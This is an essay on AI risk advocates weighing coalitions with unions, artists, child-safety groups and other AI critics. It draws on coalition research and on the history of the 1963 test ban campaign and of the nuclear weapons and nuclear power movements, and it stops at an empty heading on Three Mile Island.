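# AI Risk Advocacy and Coalitions with Anti-Technology Movements

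## What a coalition is and how it can help or hurt a cause

AI risk advocates campaign to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe or human extinction, whether by regulation, a pause in development or a treaty between governments. Unions, artists, parents, churches, environmentalists and people who live near proposed data centers (the large computing sites on which AI runs) also object to AI, mostly for reasons unrelated to extinction. By 2026, some of these groups were asking for the same laws as the risk advocates. Risk advocates therefore have to decide whether to campaign alongside the other groups, and on what terms.

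Earlier movements faced the same choice. Opponents of nuclear weapons had to decide whether to work with opponents of nuclear power, and campaigners for pure food laws and campaigners against pornography both worked with people whose beliefs they did not share. Their experience is probably the best available evidence on how such alliances help or hurt a cause, though none of them dealt with a technology quite like AI.

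"Anti-technology movement" is a convenient label for organized opposition to a technology or its industry, whatever the reason. Many of the people it covers reject it. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, says it wants to propel innovation as well as protect workers. Kate Gage's guide to AI politics, *The AI Factions*, describes a camp of "AI populists" who are open to the technology but object to the wealth and power that come with it.

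### Who objects to AI, and why

AI risk advocates believe that companies may soon build machines more capable than people without knowing how to give them the right goals, and that such machines could escape control and kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for an international halt on these grounds. Its evidence is mostly the opinion of people in the field. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. This is an odd premise for a protest movement, because it implies that the industry's product is enormously powerful and many of the people who believe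 it work in the industry.

The other critics start elsewhere:

- Unions think employers will use AI against workers. The signers of the letter in Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) warn of discrimination and lost workplace rights.
- Artists object that AI companies trained their models on copyrighted work without asking or paying.
- Child-safety campaigners think that chatbots harm children, for instance by cultivating emotional attachment, and that the companies should answer for it.
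- Some religious opponents see an offense against God. Nicky Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, quotes a leading figure of the American populist right who calls the industry's work one of "the most blasphemous endeavors".
- Environmentalists think data centers use too much energy and water for anything they give back.
- Residents near a proposed site may have no view of AI at all. They object to the building and to what it could do to their electricity bills.
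- Other critics think AI is overhyped, and that the damage comes from products that do not work as their sellers claim. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a related complaint: faulty and discriminatory systems have already hurt people, while official interest in extinction mostly drew governments closer to the companies.

A group's premise is its belief about what is wrong, and its demand is what it asks a government or company to do. *The anti-AI uprising is here*, by the journalist Sam Bright (2026), lists unpaid authors, water, vanishing jobs and human extinction in a few lines, as if they were a single complaint. Most of the premises behind opposition to AI are compatible, but one pair conflicts. Risk advocates fear that AI will work too well, while people who think it is overhyped expect it to keep working badly. Both groups could still sign a petition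 for mandatory testing.

Groups that make the same demand for different reasons may not notice the difference until someone drafts exemptions. Suppose a state legislator proposes a two-year halt to training any AI model above a certain size, and both a screenwriters' union and a group that fears extinction endorse the bill. An AI company then offers an amendment exempting companies that license every script and book they train on. The union would get what it wanted, but the other group would get nothing, because the model it fears would still be trained on schedule, using licensed scripts. If the amendment instead exempted any model that passes an outside test of whether its operators can shut it down, the risk group might accept, but the writers would get nothing.

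Real campaigns split in the same way. Gage writes that child-safety groups agree that AI companies should be accountable. Some of them want laws that make companies check users' ages. Civil liberties groups that also call for accountability see age checks as an identity checkpoint for the whole internet and oppose the bills outright.

### Kinds of alliance

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of the sociological research, defines a coalition as distinct organizations pooling resources to pursue shared goals. That covers both groups that plan a single march together and groups that share a name and an office for ten years, and the difference matters a great deal here.

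Members of a limited coalition agree to work together on one demand or one vote and nothing else. In November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the child-safety group Heat Initiative, sued five AI companies together. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) names bioweapons and cyberattacks as the danger, and ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs want the court to halt further development. Each plaintiff keeps its own program. The Economic Policy Institute's letter to Congress involved less cooperation. Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, added its name after the organizers had already sent the letter.

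A joined movement goes much further, with groups that began with different causes adopting one list of demands and campaigning under one name. The closest thing to this in AI politics is Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which its sponsors finished at a meeting in New Orleans that January. One of its 33 principles would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Others deal with monopolies, children's emotional attachment to chatbots, personal data and legal personhood for machines. The signers include Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against the most powerful AI, as well as the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration is still not a full merger, since the signers agree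 only with the "spirit" of the principles. A separate Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organizations, with Future of Life Institute's Anthony Aguirre among its founders, now runs standing projects on policy and messaging.

A conflationary alliance is an alliance of any size held together by a word that its members understand differently without realizing it. Andrew Critch coined the term in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), using "consciousness" as his example. Between 2008 and 2018, he pressed about thirty people, mostly academics, to describe what they meant by the word. He got seventeen different answers, including introspection, a sense of purpose, being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and knowing which way is up. More than 80% seemed surprised by the others' answers. Nearly all of them valued whatever they had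 in mind, so they could agree that conscious beings matter. Critch argues that such an alliance grows because of the confusion, and that its members have a reason to resist clear definitions, which would split them into factions. In one of his invented exchanges, a woman keeps eating her pork chop after a friend objects that pigs are conscious. She replies that scientists have no agreed account of consciousness and that she believes only humans have it.

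Critch kept few notes and reported the interviews from memory, and one reader who liked the concept thought the essay did little to prove that an alliance around "consciousness" exists. Still, the concept describes the way words are used in AI politics fairly well. Critch suggested "safety" as another candidate without arguing for it. By Gage's account, "safety" means preventing extinction to one camp, preventing discrimination to another and protecting children to a third, while the technology industry's allies on the right see it as an excuse for rules that shield the biggest companies. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compares it to "election integrity", which everyone also supports. "Pro-human" may be becoming similarly vague. The 33 principles define the phrase, but endorsing them in spirit brings back much of the vagueness.

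Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for groups that support the same regulation, some for moral reasons and others for profit. It comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which observed that both groups support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists do so on moral grounds, and bootleggers do so because the laws shut their competitors for a day. The two groups don't have to meet, so they often aren't a coalition, but Yandle thought that lasting regulation tends to need both, one to supply the public argument and the other to supply money and pressure. His *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) added that the commercial partner cares mostly about the details of the rule. A bootlegger benefits from a ban on Sunday sales but not from a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive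 scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulfur coal, because their cleaner rivals lost their advantage.

R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, points out that alliances between campaigners and industry need not be cynical, because people in an industry can share the campaigners' worries. But it argues that the resulting rules still tend to burden small firms most. Critics on both the left and right make this charge against AI risk advocates, and the funding gives them some support. Anthropic, which gave $20 million, is the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI regulation, though the donation doesn't show whether Anthropic would profit from the rules.

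### What researchers find about coalitions

Van Dyke and Amos identify five factors that help coalitions form, and they stress personal ties most. A few people who belong to several organizations can account for much of who joins. For example, past collaboration and the connections of five activists explained which groups entered Win Without War, a coalition against the Iraq war. Organizations with broad aims and a clear division of labor join more readily than single-issue groups. Threats push groups together, and so do opportunities, such as a vote that looks winnable. Money helps, although a shortage of it can also drive groups to pool what they have. The fifth factor is shared ideology, but researchers disagree about its role.

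Most of the literature treats some common outlook as necessary for a coalition, and Van Dyke and Holly McCammon's analysis of many studies found it a critical condition and sometimes a sufficient one. But Jeffrey Haydu's study of the pure food campaign found that its groups wanted the same law for quite different reasons, and Haydu thinks the variety helped. Van Dyke and Amos explain the difference by how closely the partners work together. Partners who meet constantly and plan together need to agree much more than those in a loose, occasional alliance. A formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands, for example, struggled to mobilize people because its members fought over strategy and message. This explanation seems plausible, though it is an inference from separate case studies, not a direct test. If it is right, groups can ignore most of what their partners believe in a limited coalition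 but not in a joined movement.

Coalitions need much the same things to survive, plus trust, which takes time to build. They can also fail because circumstances change. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, worked with other feminist groups in the early 1970s on the Equal Rights Amendment and against domestic violence. After *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a defining issue for feminists, the group had trouble finding partners, even though its own position had not changed.

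The review discusses success only briefly, and acknowledges this. Paul Almeida found that campaigns against privatization and austerity in Latin America did better where activists built broad coalitions, and other studies agree. It is hard to know how much of this success was due to breadth, because a cause's popularity both attracts partners and wins votes.

### Five measures

Most quantitative research on coalitions measures only whether they won their demands, which is the easiest thing to ask about any case. Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries. Coalitions of diverse interests succeeded more often than uniform ones on issues that drew many lobbyists, but less often on obscure issues. AI regulation in general is now a prominent issue, so the finding favors broad coalitions there. But a broad coalition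 may well be a burden on the technical rules that AI risk advocates often depend on, such as how to test a model.

A campaign can also win its demand without achieving its aim, as in the invented example of the union and its partner. Sometimes the aim itself changes. The Ogoni people of the Niger Delta wanted autonomy and indigenous rights, but they played these down and emphasized pollution and economic exploitation to gain the support of Greenpeace and Amnesty International. Capture happens when a partner's aims replace those for which a campaign was founded, and the signs can be slight. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin 2026), the press release for the declaration, Aguirre mentions harmed children, lost jobs and the power of a few billionaires, but not extinction. This is hardly capture, since the ban on superintelligence is in the text, but capture would shift the campaign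 in the same direction.

The third measure is whether anyone could revise the policy, or the movement's own position, if the facts changed. Lock-in occurs when a movement keeps a position after the reasons for it have changed. Partners make this more likely because the movement needs their consent to change its position. Yandle made a similar point about regulation, which he thought was hard to reform because it came out of a political bargain that was hard to reach. The declaration includes a condition for lifting its ban on superintelligence, but someone who opposes AI as blasphemy would presumably want the ban to stay whatever the scientists concluded.

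Credibility matters more to AI risk advocates than to most campaigners, because so much of their case rests on expert opinion. If a coalition partner makes a weak claim about water use or insists that AI does not work, that can damage the advocates' credibility with the officials and scientists they need. The partnership may also gain them a hearing among people who have never worried about extinction but do worry about their children. Their reputation is already under attack. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) notes that prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as doomerism.

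An alliance can split opinion along party lines or help prevent that split. A cause tied to one party gains and loses support as that party's fortunes change. Much of the American movement against the Iraq war faded after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its supporters had seen Republican leadership as the problem. In 2026, opposition to AI still came from both left and right. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) describes one coalition on the right. In *Scoop*, Maria Curi (2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, would appear at an event with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. That breadth may protect the issue in elections without winning any particular rule. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Maraam Dwidar (2021)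 studied comments that groups signed together on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. She found that agencies favored coalitions made up of different kinds of organizations, but did not favor bipartisan ones.

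## The fallout campaign and the test ban treaty of 1963

In the 1950s, many Americans who feared nuclear war wanted to end the arms race, and many parents wanted milk without radioactive material in it. Both groups asked their government to stop testing nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. The treaty removed most of the danger to milk but did very little to reduce the danger of war, and within about a year much of the campaign had disappeared.

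### Fallout and the baby teeth

Fear of nuclear war had already produced one movement. In 1945, scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which had about 3,000 members at its height and campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *Nuclear Protest Movements*, this movement shrank in the early Cold War, when Americans came to fear the Soviet Union more than the bomb. Concern about fallout from nuclear tests later revived the movement.

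A nuclear explosion in the open air throws radioactive material into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring down this fallout, sometimes thousands of miles away. Fallout contains strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. Plants absorb it from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from the Committee for Nuclear Information in St. Louis, estimated that about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk. Strontium-90 takes almost 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, and its radiation can reach the bone marrow, where blood cells form.

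American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and by 1959 strontium-90 had appeared in American wheat and milk. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), calls the result a "full-blown fallout scare". Wittner recounts that Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, predicted in 1957 that the tests up to then would cause a million early deaths and leave 200,000 children with serious defects. In 2002, a federal study estimated that fallout had caused 15,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Pauling's estimate also covered other countries and harms besides cancer, so the federal figure doesn't show whether he exaggerated, but it suggests that parents were right to worry.

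After a federal report suggested that the St. Louis region was a radioactive hot spot, local scientists and residents founded the Committee for Nuclear Information in the spring of 1958. Missouri Encyclopedia counts 185 charter members, of whom 93 were women, 36 were doctors and 12 were clergy. That August the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists collect baby teeth, which retain strontium-90 that a child absorbed while the teeth were forming. The committee began collecting in December. A federal grant of $197,454 paid for the laboratory. Volunteers handed out forms in schools, churches and libraries, and each donor received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". St. Louis families gave 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960 and about 320,000 by the end of the project, around 1970.

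In 1963 the researchers announced that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirtyfold since 1951. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) gives a more famous figure, that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. That figure could not have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 would not have started losing teeth until about 1969. The researchers measured exposure, not illness. Mangano's group later compared stored teeth and found that people who had died of cancer by age 50 had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their teeth as healthy people, though Mangano does not consider the finding conclusive.

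### One demand, two premises

The St. Louis committee said its purpose was to give the public accurate information about radiation. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) had much broader aims. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, and several peace activists launched it in November 1957, and it grew to about 25,000 members.

SANE's advertisements relied heavily on children. One showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". Another warned of thousands of malformed babies, and Time's *The Atom* reported on it with little sympathy. But SANE's pamphlet *A Nuclear test ban treaty now* (1961), which set out its full case, listed fallout fourth among five reasons for a ban, after progress toward disarmament, fewer countries with nuclear weapons, and less chance that anyone would use them in a small war. SANE's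 leaders worried about fallout too, but the organization cared more about preventing nuclear war, even though fallout brought in its supporters.

Others in the campaign gave the premises different weight. In 1958 Pauling released a petition for a test ban treaty signed by 11,000 scientists from 49 countries, including 2,875 Americans. Scientists could sign it because they worried about genetic damage or because they wanted peace. Women Strike for Peace, which began in Washington in 1961, quickly organized demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities, and wanted the ban as a step toward disarmament. The groups kept their own names and programs and did not form a single movement. Their shared demand was popular. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the government to continue a pause in testing that had begun the year before.

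SANE did not ask its supporters why they opposed testing, but it did exclude Communists. After Senator Thomas Dodd charged in 1960 that Communists had infiltrated the organization, its board barred them and revoked the charter of its New York branch. Pauling and several other leaders resigned, and the student wing broke away. The purge may have protected SANE's access to politicians, but it drove away many of the organization's most energetic members. Boyer thinks it also helped turn the student radicals of the 1960s against the older peace groups.

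### Why the treaty left out underground tests

In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West took only six weeks to agree on what policing a test ban would require. The three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In *The Test Ban*, the physicist Matthew Sands complained that the powers still had no treaty more than four years after the talks began.

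The main obstacle was inspection. Instruments outside a country can detect an explosion in the air or under water, partly from the radioactive debris. A small underground explosion may release no debris, and its tremor can look like an earthquake's, so the American government wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to SANE, in early 1961 the Americans were asking for 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets were offering three.

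After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the U.S. and Soviet governments became more willing to settle. Cousins carried messages between President John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. Wittner, writing for OpEdNews, says that Cousins also drafted part of the conciliatory speech of June 10, 1963, in which Kennedy announced talks on a comprehensive ban. On July 25, negotiators in Moscow initialed only a partial ban, covering the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. The next evening, in his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) explained that the treaty "prohibits only those tests that we ourselves can police".

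The negotiators drew this line to make the treaty verifiable, but it also separated the campaign's two premises almost exactly, because the debris that helps foreign instruments detect a test also contaminates milk. Kennedy addressed both groups in the speech, mentioning children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood" and a "perilous nuclear arms race". He acknowledged that the treaty would not reduce stockpiles or halt the production of weapons.

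In a 1961 pamphlet, SANE dismissed a ban on atmospheric tests and larger underground ones as a "half-treaty" with "severe psychological disadvantages and few political or military advantages". The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests of any size, yet SANE campaigned for the Senate to approve it. Presumably SANE found a partial ban more acceptable after two years of renewed testing and a near war over Cuba.

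### Testing after 1963

The counts below come from Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Country | Through 1963 | From 1964 | 1959–1963 | 1964–1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 | 153 | 229 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 | 138 | 75 |

The treaty seems to have had little effect on the pace of testing. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two-thirds of their tests after it. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, and Boyer point out that testing increased, which is true of the United States in the first few years. But the five years before 1964 included a pause of almost three years, and Soviet tests fell by nearly half in the next five. The United States averaged about 26 tests a year from 1951 through 1963 and about 24 from 1964 until it stopped testing in 1992.

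The treaty also did little to limit the weapons. Some American underground tests were of bombs 50 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and by the 1970s a single missile could carry up to 16 separately aimed warheads.

The treaty largely rid the air of fallout. Every American test since June 1963 has been underground, though some leaked radioactive material. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere, but Mangano reports that researchers in several European countries found sharp falls in the strontium-90 in baby teeth after the treaty took effect. The scientist in charge of the St. Louis laboratory later estimated that if testing had continued at the 1962 rate through 1965, the city's one-year-olds would have absorbed a hundred times as much strontium-90.

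### What happened to SANE

The St. Louis committee had got what it wanted. It renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and moved on to other kinds of pollution.

SANE and its allies lost support quickly after the treaty. Paradowski (2022) writes in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)* that the treaty calmed public anxiety about fallout and sped up a decline in SANE's membership, but gives no figures. The Student Peace Union's convention had once drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965.

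The Vietnam War, which many accounts blame, can't explain the first collapse, since the Student Peace Union folded almost a year before the major American escalation of February 1965. The war certainly explains why SANE did not recover. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. SANE's executive director, Donald Keys, preferred to work on disarmament, yet he asked, "But is there any choice?" Keys and Cousins resigned in 1967 as other leaders moved toward the radical wing of the antiwar movement. That shift was closer to capture than anything the fallout campaigners had done.

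The end of fallout is the obvious alternative explanation, but the treaty also came with a thaw in the Cold War, and Meyer argues that disarmament movements usually fade when governments appear to be managing the problem. Polls can't separate these causes. Boyer also lists the growing enthusiasm for nuclear power, which officials presented as the atom's peaceful side, and a loss of immediacy once the tests were out of sight. In 1967 the psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed that missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled". Strontium-90 couldn't be tasted either, but parents had known it was in their children's milk.

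### How much credit the campaign deserves

Wittner, probably the leading historian of the movement, writes that public protest contributed substantially to the 1958 pause in testing and to the first arms control treaties. Accounts of the tooth survey often claim more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* credits evidence of this kind with convincing leaders to sign the treaty. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests the survey probably also helped persuade President Dwight Eisenhower to suspend tests, but the suspension began in October 1958, before the committee had collected any teeth.

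The survey may have influenced the treaty. Eric Reiss, a St. Louis physician, presented its results to the Senate, and Kennedy's science adviser also received them. However, PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* acknowledges that Kennedy was already seeking a ban, and his predecessor had proposed a limited one in 1959. Kennedy's address praised soldiers and diplomats and did not mention protesters, but this is weak evidence against the campaign's influence because, as Meyer points out, political leaders rarely credit protest for their decisions. The campaign probably made atmospheric testing unpopular enough that ending it was politically advantageous, and the missile crisis made both governments more willing to act.

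### A gain or a settlement

Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at MIT, wrote in 1975 that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". Alvarez and Mangano (2022) agree that it did not slow the buildup of weapons, but call it the first global environmental agreement. The treaty's defenders can also point out that it showed the superpowers could agree, and that more agreements followed, including the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

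The 1963 treaty was close to a complete success for people who opposed testing because of fallout. Whether it was a success for opponents of the arms race depends on whether they could have won more by refusing a partial treaty. Wittner thinks that popular pressure to end testing, and through it the arms race, declined because fallout was no longer a major public concern. That is probably right, but it doesn't follow that the pressure would otherwise have succeeded. In 1959, most of the public supported the campaign and a pause in testing was already in force, but the campaign still could not get a comprehensive treaty because resolving the dispute over inspections depended partly on Moscow. Refusing the partial treaty to keep up the pressure would also have meant letting strontium-90 continue to contaminate milk, which nobody in SANE could have wanted.

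A fairer criticism is that SANE recruited people through their concern about fallout and did not persuade enough of them to care about the arms race before the fallout stopped. One of SANE's main arguments for a full ban was that it would keep other countries from building reliable nuclear weapons. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and India, Pakistan and North Korea later carried out all of theirs underground.

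## How opposition to nuclear weapons and to nuclear power was joined in the United States

Many Americans who feared the bomb in the 1950s and 1960s had high hopes for nuclear power. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a program to spread civilian nuclear technology. The first American nuclear power plant opened in 1957, and by 1973 there were 37. Boyer describes how Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who ran the Atomic Energy Commission for most of the 1960s, promised cheap electricity, medical wonders and abundant harvests. In a 1967 speech titled "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?", Seaborg answered no and did not mention the country's nuclear weapons, which the commission also made. That year the strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the bright hopes for civilian nuclear energy "an emotional counterweight" to the thought of nuclear destruction.

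Ten years later, several of the best-known American peace organizers were demanding a ban on nuclear power as well as the abolition of nuclear weapons. The fight against reactors gave them recruits, tactics and places to protest. But the two movements never fully merged, and most people in the joint organizations seem to have kept caring mainly about the cause that brought them there.

### Local disputes over reactors

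The first opponents of reactors were often people who lived nearby. *Antinuclear movement of the 1970s* (Clouatre, 2022) describes small protests against the plans of particular utilities. Environmentalists worried mainly about the cooling water that plants return to rivers and lakes. In 1971 a court restricted a plant on Chesapeake Bay, which delayed it and raised its cost, and opponents elsewhere then filed their own lawsuits. Many Americans also refused to have radioactive waste stored in their region. A person could object to reactors for any of these reasons and still support nuclear weapons.

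National groups soon joined in. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged plants' permits, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader became one of the campaign's public faces. But polls showed that a sizable majority of Americans wanted more nuclear plants. In 1976 Californians voted two to one against Proposition 15, which would have stopped new plants in the state and begun to phase out the existing ones. A peace group that opposed reactors was therefore taking a much less popular position than the demand for a test ban had been in 1959.

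### What the two causes had in common

Radiation was the oldest link between the two causes. The campaign against fallout had taught parents to fear strontium-90, which reactors also produce. *Survival in the Nuclear Age*, an article that several activists wrote for the Harvard student newspaper in 1977, listed it among the reactor wastes that would need storage for centuries. Some of the same people were also active in both causes. The biologist Barry Commoner, who had warned about fallout in the 1950s, was a prominent opponent of nuclear power by the end of the 1970s.

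Plutonium connected reactors to war more directly. As a reactor runs, some of its uranium fuel turns into plutonium, and a chemical process called reprocessing can separate the plutonium for use in new fuel or in a bomb. According to Garrison and the other activists, a large reactor made 400 pounds of plutonium a year and a bomb needed only 17, so one reactor would make enough for about 23 bombs a year. India showed that the danger was real in May 1974, when it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

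The argument from plutonium is sound, but it supports a narrower demand than the activists made. India made the plutonium for its test in a research reactor, not a power station. The American government made the plutonium for its bombs in its own reactors, so closing every commercial plant would not have removed any American warheads. The Indian test was a reason to restrict exports and reprocessing, and in April 1977 President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely without giving up nuclear power. To justify a ban on American reactors, activists needed other reasons, such as accidents, waste or a general distrust of the technology.

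Some antinuclear activists had gained experience opposing the Vietnam War. Slonecker's *Living the Movement* (2009) follows the staff of Liberation News Service, which sent articles to hundreds of underground newspapers. In August 1968, one faction took the printing press from the service's basement in Harlem and moved to Montague Farm, a commune in rural Massachusetts. After a utility proposed a reactor nearby, Sam Lovejoy, who lived at the farm, knocked down its 500-foot weather tower in February 1974 and turned himself in. According to Narco News, the judge told the jury to acquit him of malicious destruction, and jurors told the press that they would have done so anyway. Slonecker sees the farm's antinuclear work partly as a way for its members to continue their politics after the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s, had broken up.

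The New Left mostly neglected nuclear weapons, as Boyer shows, and SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name in 1969. Some activists who had left the weapons issue to oppose the Vietnam War returned to it after campaigning against nuclear reactors.

### Seabrook

The Clamshell Alliance formed in July 1976 to stop construction of a nuclear plant at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast. On August 1, eighteen residents of the state walked down the railroad tracks to the site. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Ukrainians took to the streets to avert a nuclear disaster* (2022), they planted maple saplings, sunflowers and corn before the police took them away. Three weeks later, a group ten times as large held a similar protest.

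About 2,000 people occupied the site the following spring, and the police began making arrests on May 1, 1977. They arrested 1,414 people, according to *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey 2016). The state held the protesters in National Guard armories, where they refused bail as a group, ran a symposium on nuclear power and made decisions by consensus, talking until everyone could accept the result. After two weeks the governor gave in and released them on favorable terms.

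The arrests did not stop the plant, but they attracted national attention, and activists elsewhere copied the alliance's methods and naming style. Massachusetts Peace Action's *From the Seabrook Occupation to the New Resurgence of Nukes* (2021), a participant's account, lists the Abalone, Crabshell and Oystershell alliances and reports a crowd of 20,000 at a 1978 Seabrook rally. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance* names low-level radiation, the risk of a major accident and the cost of construction among the issues that drew people in, all of which were reasons to oppose a power plant regardless of one's views on the arms race.

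### Mobilization for Survival

On April 23, 1977, a week before the Seabrook occupation, 118 people from 49 organizations met in Philadelphia and founded Mobilization for Survival. Norma Becker, Sidney Lens and Sidney Peck, its leading organizers, came from the pacifist and antiwar movements. The groups at the meeting were mostly peace and religious organizations, including Women Strike for Peace, which had demonstrated for the test ban. By the end of the year, the new organization had four goals:

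- zero nuclear weapons
- a ban on nuclear power
- an end to the arms race
- public money for human needs, such as health care and housing, instead of weapons

Weissberg (1977) wrote in *Report on Mobilization for Survival National Convention* that the original call did not include the demand about nuclear power and that the organizers added it after Seabrook. This claim needs some caution because Weissberg was reporting to a small Trotskyist party that wanted influence in the antinuclear movement. The call sent out that year did mention nuclear energy in its first sentence, but the rest of the letter was almost entirely about weapons and ended by asking for total disarmament. Most of the events on its calendar concerned Hiroshima, military spending or a United Nations session on disarmament. The ban on nuclear power looks like an addition to a disarmament program, whenever the organizers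 added it.

The organizers' leaflet gave several reasons for joining the two causes. It said that power plants produce ingredients for bombs, that American companies were selling the equipment and knowledge to developing countries, and that reactor materials could cause cancer, especially in children. Its broadest reason was that weapons and reactors were both products of "a technology we do not know how to control", which would have applied to much besides nuclear energy.

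Mobilization for Survival also had a strategic reason for its breadth. Garrison's article, whose writers all belonged to the group, explained that a movement with a narrow aim can collapse once it achieves that aim. They had watched this happen after the Vietnam War ended in 1975, when the antiwar coalition drifted apart and even American involvement in the overthrow of Chile's elected government could not revive it. SANE had suffered in much the same way after the 1963 treaty. Four very large goals avoided that problem because nobody was going to achieve them soon, but they also left members with no prospect of an early victory and no obvious way to tell which goal should come first.

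The question of priorities came up at the organization's first convention, held in Chicago in December 1977. About 400 people attended, and Weissberg estimated that three-quarters came from the traditional peace movement and religious groups. Delegates endorsed actions for both causes, including another occupation of Seabrook and protests at two weapons-related sites: Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for hydrogen bombs, and a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, built to reprocess spent reactor fuel.

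Barnwell was probably the best example of how the causes were connected, since its purpose was to extract plutonium from civilian fuel. Yet Weissberg describes a thinly disguised attempt by disarmament activists to postpone the protest there, on the grounds that it would draw attention from the Rocky Flats protest on the same weekend. The Palmetto Alliance, the South Carolina group that had called the Barnwell protest, refused.

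Delegates called the opponents of reactors "the energy people". The leaders proposed a structure that would have given national antinuclear groups seats in the leadership, and many regional caucuses also wanted one of the national coordinators to be an opponent of nuclear power. Weissberg thought the leaders would rather have avoided nuclear power but couldn't, because it was their only issue with a real movement behind it. Most of the energy people saw no reason to dissolve their organizations or put off their own fights. They had come hoping to find a national structure they could use.

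The organization's religious task force even suggested asking anti-abortion groups to endorse cuts in the arms budget, because they were "pro-life". Weissberg saw this as a sign of weakness. The idea was arguably the most realistic alliance anyone proposed at the convention, since it required only one endorsement and no joint program.

By July 1978 the two movements had settled into a looser arrangement. The Socialist Workers Party (1978), for which Weissberg had written, told organizers in a letter that Mobilization for Survival put most of its effort into disarmament and wasn't trying to be an umbrella for both movements, though it encouraged joint actions. Mobilization for Survival had just held a large peace demonstration in New York. Opponents of nuclear power were planning their own national conference in Louisville. They expected to argue there over tactics, because the organizers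 of the latest Seabrook protest had turned it into a legal rally. Mobilization for Survival had the program of a joined movement but in practice worked more like a limited coalition.

### Three Mile Island and two rallies in Washington

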